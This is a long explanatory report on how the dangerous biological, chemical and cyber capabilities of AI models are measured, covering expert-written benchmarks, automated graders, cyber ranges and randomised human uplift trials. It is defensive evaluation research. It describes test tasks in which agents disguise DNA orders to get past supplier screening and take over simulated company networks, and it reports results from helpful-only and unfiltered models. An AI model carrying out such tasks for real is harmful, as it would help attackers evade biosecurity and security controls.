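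Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience in virology and averaged just under six years. SecureBio found the project hard to explain in a cold email, although many people joined that way. Talking to dozens of virologists at their professional society's annual meeting worked well. Each contributor described a laboratory problem from experience and asked what had gone wrong or what to do next. Of the final questions, 221 include an image, because virologists often have to judge a result by eye.

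Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither writers nor reviewers knowing who the others were. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with a search engine and threw out any they could answer. This filter makes the test much more useful for judging uplift, since an attacker already has a search engine. SecureBio limited the test to virology methods with potential for misuse and closely related methods, and left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

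For the expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which areas they knew best and gave each one questions from those areas. This is fairer than giving every virologist the whole test, because a specialist in one family of viruses may never have used the methods needed for another. According to AI Frontiers, nobody answered questions they had written or reviewed.

| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists outscored |
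|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% on average | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the earliest model to outscore the median virologist on this test. The test became available more than a year after the model's release.

A score of 22% seems very low for specialists working in their own areas. The format may be part of the reason, since several of the listed statements can be right. If a question lists five statements and gives credit only for picking exactly the right ones, there are 31 possible answers and a guesser scores about 3%. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. It thinks models do well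 because they have learned from advice that many specialists have written down.

If that is right, o3's result shows that the model is good at predicting what a small panel of virologists would recommend. That is useful to someone stuck on a laboratory problem, but it doesn't mean that o3 is better at virology than 94% of virologists. The panel can also be wrong. SecureBio found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it has begun to ask how to measure progress where expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

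Published scores on the test are easy to misread because there are several versions. OpenAI has used a set of 350 unpublished questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version with 279 questions but leaves out the 172 that need an image and reports results on the other 107. Experts score 21.1% on that text-only part, close to their score on the whole test. But a high score on it doesn't show that a model can work out from a photograph why cells are dying.

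### Protocols that nobody has published

A model may do well on a troubleshooting question because its training data included the procedure and online complaints about it. OpenAI tried to prevent this with TroubleshootingBench, a test described in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each procedure they wrote three questions, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. After independent experts reviewed them, the test had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

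Another 12 PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for models. With only 12 people, that figure depends on the third- and fourth-highest scores, so recruiting one or two stronger scientists could have raised it noticeably. GPT-5's reasoning version scored one percentage point higher than o3. OpenAI was still using the test in April 2026, for GPT-5.5.

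OpenAI's results on another test, ProtocolQA, suggest that question format can greatly affect scores. Test-takers must explain how to fix serious errors inserted into published procedures. On the original multiple-choice version, human experts averaged 79% and o3 scored 78%, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer questions and gave them to 19 PhD scientists, whose median score was 42%. None of the models OpenAI tested reached that score. The two groups included different experts, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the drop was probably mostly due to removing the answer options.

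Chemistry has mainly had to rely on multiple-choice questions. The chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark from 2024, has about 400 of them. Specialists wrote them about knowledge close to the dangerous kind and left out the most sensitive material. The answers are easy to grade automatically, because a program only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one. But if the chemist's question about the brown dye were multiple-choice, one of the four options would be that the vessel loses heat too slowly, and the model would only have to recognise the right answer.

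*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes the same criticism, that real attackers face open-ended problems with no options to choose from. It also notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP's questions correctly, while studies of several models found no significant uplift over the internet. A high score on WMDP is therefore weak evidence of danger, though a very low one would be fairly good evidence of safety. OpenAI's method would suit chemistry well, since process chemists have many unpublished records of batches that went wrong.

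### Rubrics and automated markers

Marking is the slow part of a test with open-ended answers. If a developer runs 156 questions ten times on each of five models, there are 7,800 answers to mark, which would take one scientist 260 hours at two minutes each. In their 2024 letter to NIST, Esvelt and colleagues suggested using one AI model to put the questions to another and score its answers against a rubric.

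The expert's judgement has to go into the rubric. For the brown dye, the chemist might give two points for saying that heat built up, one for connecting this with the size of the vessel and one for a remedy that would work. She would also list the remedies that would make the batch boil over, and give no points to an answer that includes one. An engineer couldn't write that last rule, because he couldn't tell a dangerous remedy from a good one. For *LifeSciBench*, a test of AI on research work in the life sciences, one specialist writes both the task and its rubric, and others review them in several rounds. The same approach makes sense for risk tests, since a reviewer can spot a correct solution that the author hadn't thought of.

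RAND compared several designs of automated marker on four sets of open-ended tasks, two of which cover specialised scientific knowledge. The best design, which uses a single rubric, had an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline markers. In a small pilot, it did about as well as a few human markers and cost several orders of magnitude less. But the human markers were not experts, so the result doesn't show that an automated marker can replace experts.

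### Two hundred answers marked twice

To check the marking program, the engineer has the chemist mark a sample of answers without seeing the program's marks. Suppose the chemist and the program each mark the same 200 answers as correct or wrong, and most of the answers are wrong because the test is hard.

| | Chemist: correct | Chemist: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: correct | 6 | 10 | 16 |
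| Program: wrong | 14 | 170 | 184 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The program and the chemist agree on 6 + 170 = 176 answers, a raw agreement of 88%. The program gives the model a score of 8%, close to the chemist's 10%. Both figures look good even though the program found only 6 of the 20 correct answers and 10 of the 16 answers it accepted are wrong.

Raw agreement misleads here because two markers who both say "wrong" most of the time will often agree by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa. The chemist marks 10% of answers correct and the program 8%. If their marks had nothing to do with each other, they would both say "correct" for 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of answers and both say "wrong" for 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%. They would therefore agree on 83.6% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that there could have been:

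kappa = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.044 / 0.164 ≈ 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that marked every answer wrong without reading it would have a kappa of 0, even though it would agree with the chemist on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%, compared with 88% for the real program. If the chemist and the real program had each accepted half the answers and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

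Kappa doesn't distinguish between the program's two kinds of mistake, and in a risk test it is much worse to mark a good answer wrong, because the test then misses real help from the model. The program did this with 14 answers. The engineer should report all four numbers in the table and ask the chemist to go through the 24 disagreements. She may find that the program rejects any answer that doesn't use the rubric's exact words. After fixing the program, the engineer needs a fresh sample, because the program will now do well on the answers used to correct it. The new sample needs more than 20 correct answers, because finding 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

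Developers don't always report enough to show how accurate an automated grader is. OpenAI uses a program to look for factual errors in GPT-5's answers. To check it, OpenAI had people judge the same claims, and they agreed with the program on 75% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the program tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may well be true, but readers can't tell from the 75% without knowing how many claims the people judged false. If the people had judged nine in ten claims true, a program that called every claim true would have agreed with them on 90%. Better methods exist, such as the statistical framework for assessing automated graders that AISI published in July 2025.

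### Biology tasks for agents

Marking is easier if the model has to produce something that ordinary software can check. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three biology tasks for AI agents, each a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. In the second, it tries to disguise a DNA order to get it past suppliers' safety checks. In the third, it writes code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Software gives partial credit for each requirement the agent's work meets, for example that the robot code runs and measures out the right amounts.

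Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. They allowed up to five hours for each task and paid $200 for each one finished. To stop the experts using AI, they had the freelancing platform take screenshots, and they compared the submissions with answers written by models. The experts worked 175 hours in total and earned roughly $40 an hour, less than half the rate for GPQA's question writers.

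| Task | People | Experts' mean score (out of 1) | Models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Disguising an order | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |

Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. Models were best at the tasks with well-documented methods and worst at disguising an order, which has no published procedure. Some of the newest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused that task every time. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores. When SecureBio tested GPT-5 in 2025, the ordinary version refused every agent task, while the helpful-only version scored 0.58 on the disguising task.

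The experts' average scores need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39 at disguising an order, well above the experts' mean of 0.22, yet it beat only 54% of them. Six of the 13 experts must therefore have scored about 0.39 or more, and the other seven close to zero. Those seven may have known the biology but got stuck on the programming. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions and note that an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand instead of writing a program. They suggest letting people use their usual tools next time and giving them feedback on their first task before they start the next. Both changes would probably raise the human scores and narrow the models' lead.

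The researchers also tested the robot code in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote the code from the supplier's instructions for a harmless kit, webcam photographs of the robot's deck and a note of which liquid was where. A human assistant loaded the code and, if the robot's software rejected it, passed the error message back to the model. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the right DNA. The success rate was higher than in the simulated task, probably because the model didn't always check its work in simulation, whereas here the error messages forced it to. Three runs with one kit are a small sample, but they are good evidence that the simulated task did not overstate what this model could do.

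### Capture the flag and simulated networks

Cybersecurity already had a suitable test, the capture-the-flag task, before AI developers needed one. A security practitioner sets up a server with a weakness and hides a string of text, called the flag, on it. Anyone who returns the right string must have got in, so marking only requires comparing two strings. UK AISI commissioned its own tasks before it adapted public ones, because its specialists knew better than the organisers of hacking contests which risks they wanted to test. Public tasks come with a free expert baseline, since hundreds of people have tried them and the organisers have recorded how long the first solution took. But those people also post their solutions online, where models can learn them.

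Practitioners also have to rate how hard each task is. OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert sorted more than 100 public tasks into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. OpenAI counts a task as solved if the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 72% of the time, since its chance of failing all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%. This rule is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but too generous if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

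An agent that completes most of a task but doesn't find the flag also scores zero. Practitioners therefore divide tasks into checkpoints, and engineers can have another model read the logs and report where an agent got stuck. Ghanem lists other weaknesses of these tasks. Most run on Linux servers, while companies also use Windows. The network is usually a handful of machines that can all connect to each other, with few false trails and no one watching for intruders. A lot of real intrusion is tedious searching, which contest organisers leave out because it would bore the players.

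A cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, puts the tedious parts back. UK AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines on its own servers so it can mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and install old software with known flaws. Its specialists also want the machines to fit into a coherent story, in which a document on one gives clues about another. Few suitable ranges existed when the institute looked. Ghanem says this is partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. The institute got help from a specialist firm, SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute thanking it for designing and building the ranges.

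Software can now produce cyber ranges in bulk. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 of them, made by placing each of 287 chains of attack steps in four network settings. Enlarging the surrounding network only moderately affected whether agents succeeded, but it increased the number of actions they took by 51–74%. Bulk production lets testers vary one thing at a time, which they can't do with a single hand-built range. Ghanem worries that generated ranges lack a coherent story.

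The institute's main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

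The 20 hours is an estimate, and the institute's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours. It also reported that the best attempt at the time had completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which accounted for about 6 of the 14 hours (43%). The later steps must therefore be much harder, so counting steps makes a model look closer to finishing than it is.

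Timing people properly is expensive even for shorter tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it timed experts on just over a third of its shorter, self-contained tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. These six matter most for judging the newest models, so it would be worth paying a dozen practitioners to spend a day on each.

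Models can finish the range partly because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alert. The range also starts with the attacker inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active monitoring and a live response to intrusions, because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

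### What the tests leave out

Written questions barely test manual skill, which is the most obvious thing lost when expert knowledge is turned into a test. Troubleshooting questions also make the task easier for the model, because the virologist who wrote them has already decided which details matter. A beginner with a failed experiment may not mention the one thing that caused the failure. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a novice to the point where they need specialist help. That is plausible for people with some training, but only trials in which beginners do the work could show whether it is true of people without any.

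Improvisation is even harder to test. Laboratory work and hacking both require noticing that a plan has failed and finding another way with whatever is available. Cai points out that the Virology Capabilities Test measures only a single question and answer, whereas a person with a real problem would describe it, try something and come back. The robot experiment did include this kind of exchange, but only about error messages, which identify exactly what to fix and which a living cell doesn't provide.

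Rubrics also narrow what counts as a good answer. A chemist can recognise a clever solution she has never seen, but a program using her rubric will probably mark it wrong. Most tests are sets of short questions, so in *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink propose longer tasks as a better measure of how useful a model is to a scientist. But longer answers can be correct in more ways, so they are harder to mark by rubric.

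These losses make it difficult to set a threshold. AI Frontiers objects that some companies' thresholds are becoming so high that virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, would score too low to cause concern. The objection is a good one, but equal scores don't mean equal danger, because a virologist who scores 22% can also do laboratory work that a model scoring 44% can't. An expert-level threshold is best used as a signal to start more expensive tests, and a developer that waits until models far exceed it will start them too late.

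UK AISI still relies on people for some of this work. In early 2025 its cyber team found that having humans grade malicious code written by models was the quickest way to get a useful signal, because such code can be written in so many ways. Ghanem also advises leaving time for specialists to explore each new model freely, since they will think of things to try that no existing test covers. Anything worrying they find can be the starting point for a new automated test.

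## Trials with human participants

Automated tests measure which questions a model can answer. To find out what a beginner can do with those answers, researchers run a randomised uplift trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. People who choose to use a chatbot may be cleverer or keener than people who don't, but random assignment spreads such differences across both groups. If the groups are large enough, any gap in results is probably due to the model.

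The term "uplift study" suggests that AI helps people, but some trials find that it makes no difference, and at least one has found that it slowed people down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the term as its main one because it doesn't specify the design, the quantity that researchers are estimating or the direction of the effect.

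### Who takes part and who marks the work

Who takes part should depend on the threat model. Gupta and colleagues left complete beginners out of most of Amazon's trial because they couldn't act on a model's instructions. They also left out more skilled people, partly because existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. That reason is weak. Random assignment puts skilled people in both groups, so they raise both scores and are more likely to hide uplift than to exaggerate it. A better reason to exclude them is that, under most companies' safety rules, the test is whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise be a threat.

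The comparison group can usually use the internet but not AI, so researchers have to block the AI-written summaries in search results as well as chatbots. They also have to decide whether to allow email and discussion forums, where participants could ask experts for help. Even if the block works perfectly, the comparison group represents fewer real beginners every year, because more of them use AI.

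Trials need domain experts to choose the proxy task and check that a competent person can do it with the materials provided. Some trials also use experts as participants, to measure how much the model helps them or to compare beginners with professionals. When participants write plans, experts have to mark them without knowing which participants had the model. Laboratory work needs fewer expert markers, because instruments can measure results such as the number of living cells.

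### Two trials on paper

In RAND's red-team study, published in January 2024, 15 teams planned a large biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues, who summarise the earlier trials, report no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.64). This is weak evidence that even those models were safe, because a trial with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect, and the chatbots, which dated from the summer of 2023, sometimes refused to help.

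OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken some biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4, or a research version of it, as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were only 0.25 and 0.41.

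None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Some correction is sensible, because a researcher who tests 20 differences at the usual 5% level should expect about one false positive. But correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and OpenAI had only about 25 people in each group it compared. Assuming that scores typically varied by about 2.5 points around the average, the true gain would have to be about two points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even without the correction. OpenAI's result therefore does not rule out a gain of one point, which could matter.

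The experts' larger gain is also a reason to keep testing skilled people, whatever the safety rules require. In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists, who scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable. These biologists could do much of the laboratory work themselves, so help with planning may be more useful to them than to a beginner.

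### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published the results of a pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. This is probably the laboratory study that OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in July 2024, because the researchers work at Los Alamos and OpenAI supplied the model and technical help.

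Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a harmless protein, a three-day task. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. A technician had checked that the task worked with the materials provided. Anyone who failed could try again.

| Result | Internet only (5 people) | With ChatGPT (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
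| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap in ChatGPT's favour at least as large as the one in the first row about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues defined success as detecting the protein, and on that measure the groups differ by one person. Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let the researchers watch every stage, but it probably raised the success rates and may have narrowed the gap.

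The researchers learned more from observing the volunteers than from the quantitative results. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. They found the voice and camera distracting and mostly relied on text. o1 did not make the red button mistake, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. They conclude that uplift studies should describe how people use AI rather than aim for statistical significance. Such descriptions are valuable for designing safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how large the effect is, which a study of ten people can't show.

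### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as keeping cells alive and assembling DNA. The materials came from low-risk laboratory stocks, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that together they wouldn't produce anything dangerous.

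Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone could use the internet. The 77 people in the AI group could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two couriers with no part in the judging shuffled the samples before passing them on.

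The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished to show whether AI helped, hurt or made no difference. Moving one finisher from the group without AI to the group with it would have reversed the order.

The researchers had expected many more participants to finish. From pilot simulations they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose the size of the trial accordingly. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had.

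Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because easier tasks leave no room to measure uplift. Hong's trial shows that researchers learn very little from the main result if almost nobody can finish with AI either. Both teams concluded that researchers should also record progress through the stages of a task. In Hong's trial, more people in the AI group than in the group without AI completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

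The clearest difference on a whole task was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and on average they did so around six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement and, unlike OpenAI, didn't correct for testing several tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the beginners in the internet group learned it.

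Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive, so AI probably helped modestly. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data than the nine successes alone.

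### Fifty-seven beginners at a desk

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest set. The AI group could consult several models and compare their answers.

In the main result, beginners with AI were reported to be 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The range is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of answers that were right. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the AI group got about three and a half times as many answers right, which is still a large effect.

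Zhang and colleagues had scores on four of the problem sets from experts who could use the internet but could not use AI or consult colleagues. Beginners with AI outscored the experts on three of the four. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and beginners without AI 5.1%. Experts did better on the fourth set, in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for beginners with AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

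Models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of beginners with AI. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some beginners were probably rejecting correct answers from the models. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where beginners with AI beat the best model alone by 27.8% to 21.1%. That result is less reliable because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on them early.

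The trial also relied on ten people without science backgrounds, alternating between working with and without AI, to answer the questions for six of the eight sets. Ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about beginners in general, however many questions they answered. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, which most beginners lack but a determined attacker might acquire. Most of the people on the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good scores. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that this gave the comparison group little motive to cheat by using AI, but the group also had little reason to spend an extra hour searching.

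Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. An AI system judged this from what participants wrote, so some may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

### Why the two trials differ

The difference can't be due to the models, because both groups of beginners mainly used systems released by mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

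| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Handling cells, DNA and instruments | Answering questions and writing code |
| Main measure | Finishing three laboratory tasks | Share of answers right |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. A beginner who doesn't understand a written question can hand in the model's answer, and a good model will often be right. In a laboratory, the beginner has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get more advice. The AI group in Hong's trial lost confidence in AI between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if the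 hard part is seeing how to do the physical work.

Models also did poorly on one part of the laboratory work that resembles a written test, often giving participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

In one of Zhang's problem sets, a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared (53.4% with AI and 58.2% without). This suggests a further explanation, that on this task AI may mostly have replaced the search for the right source. The evidence is weak because participants accidentally missed part of the instructions and some models refused to help, but running the same task with and without the paper would be an easy test.

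The two headline numbers are also on different scales. Hong's cell culture result is a ratio of success rates, 1.25. Converted to an odds ratio like Zhang's, it is about 1.8, which is still much smaller than Zhang's result. If both results are right, AI helps beginners a great deal with finding and reasoning about information but only somewhat with laboratory work. An attacker needs to do both, so as long as laboratory skill is the main obstacle, the smaller effect better indicates how much AI would help with a whole project.

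### A chemical trial, and cybersecurity

The chemical part of Amazon's trial had 137 participants. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned for six hours with a search engine and then had four hours to revise their plans with the model. Facilitators removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans to keep the markers from guessing who had used AI.

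Marking took a lot of expert time. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and another joined if two scores were far apart. The chemical part produced 182 plans, so each of its 12 technical experts had about 30 to mark. The experts gave only scores. Gupta and colleagues told them not to supply missing details or explain which steps were wrong, so nobody wrote an improved version of a plan.

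The experts rated the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, though neither field showed material uplift. A model can apparently explain chemistry very well without improving plans much, perhaps because people can also find good explanations with a search engine.

On average, the technical experts gave a chemical plan an 11% chance of getting as far as releasing the agent and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would harm a hundred people or more. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues used, attackers released a chemical in 214 of 387 plots but caused that many casualties in only 11. The scenario specified a large public event, which many real plots didn't target, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the experts' percentages are better for comparing plans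 than for predicting attacks.

Researchers have run uplift trials in cybersecurity too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, including trials in cybersecurity. These trials are easier to run in some ways because they need no laboratory. But people can get less out of a model than the model achieves alone, as Zhang's beginners did, so a human trial in cybersecurity may understate the risk from AI agents.

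### Finding people and keeping them

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners in the summer of 2025. The 16 who agreed to take part discussed 16 trials, six of them mainly about biology. The trials ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Twelve of the research teams included domain experts. Most teams recruited participants through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. These methods recruit people who are easy to reach, and most of them are not the people described in a threat model.

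A strict definition of "beginner" can require many invitations. For Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, partly through professors and student mailing lists. More than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their courses, military links and experience with chatbots. Staff checked every registration by hand, and the results include 527 people, about one in 13 of those invited.

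Hong and colleagues advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Participants had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. This schedule favours students on their summer break, and 81% of participants were undergraduates. Half were studying a biological science, so the results probably apply better to capable students than to a malicious amateur working alone.

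Participants earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. At Massachusetts's minimum wage of $15 an hour, those hours would cost about $340,000, before any bonus, laboratory rent or staff salaries. The two groups had to work in separate rooms so that they wouldn't share answers, and the laboratory ran morning and afternoon shifts to fit everyone in.

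Pay can distort a trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that paying participants could substitute for an attacker's motivation, but warn that pay may attract unusual people and shouldn't be so high that volunteers feel unable to refuse. Ethics committees approved both laboratory trials, and Los Alamos recommends such a review even where the law doesn't require one. These committees look mainly at harm to participants, so Hong and colleagues also had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous. Two funders had seats on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models under test, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

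In Hong's trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers included everyone in the main analysis and treated those who left as not having finished. This is the safer choice, because people who find a task hopeless are more likely to quit, and leaving them out would make both groups look better than they were. Thirteen of the 25 were in the AI group and 12 in the other, so drop-out probably didn't bias the comparison much.

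Four people in the internet group admitted to sometimes using AI to help them study. Removing them changed none of the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it. Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and those disappointed with their group may try less hard.

Participants' skill with AI is harder to standardise than their laboratory skill. Most of the practitioners cited in *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in a safety trial should have some training in AI or already know the tools. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general training before assigning the groups, so the training couldn't cause a difference between them. Four hours may not have been enough, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell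 culture.

### When the model changes before the results arrive

Paskov and colleagues sorted the practitioners' complaints into nine challenges, such as measuring the right thing, controlling what the comparison group can use and recruiting suitable people. They judged most of these to be familiar problems that AI makes worse. They considered only one specific to AI, which was ensuring that participants receive the planned treatment, because a company can update a model or its safety filters in the middle of a trial.

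Hong and Zhang both added new models during their trials. OpenAI released GPT-5 late in Hong's trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. Zhang's participants got Claude Opus 4 halfway through, and only 11% used it. Adding new models is realistic, since an attacker would switch too, but the result then can't be attributed to any particular model. The practitioners' alternative is to use one fixed version until the trial ends, which makes the result clearer but means it applies to an old model.

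Most results are about old models. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst the newest models could do. Some finished trials may also never be published. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public and four were under review, but the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three, for security or commercial reasons.

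One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". That is fair for some of the smaller trials but too harsh for Hong's, which registered its main outcome in advance and did not tell the judges which group each participant was in. Other researchers in the study said that their field prefers uplift trials because they produce numbers, and that it undervalues watching and interviewing people. The problem with the red buttons at Los Alamos supports their view, because a success rate would not have revealed it.

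Running a trial like Hong's for every new model would be far too slow. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a few large trials, possibly shared between several organisations, to find exactly where AI helps beginners. Experts would then turn those points into automated tests for later models. These trials could also check existing tests. If the models that score best on troubleshooting questions don't help beginners most in the laboratory, developers should give those scores less weight.

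## How domain scientists and machine-learning teams work together

A good test needs a scientist who knows what a dangerous answer looks like and an engineer who can get the model to give the best answer it can. How well they work together depends partly on who employs the scientist.

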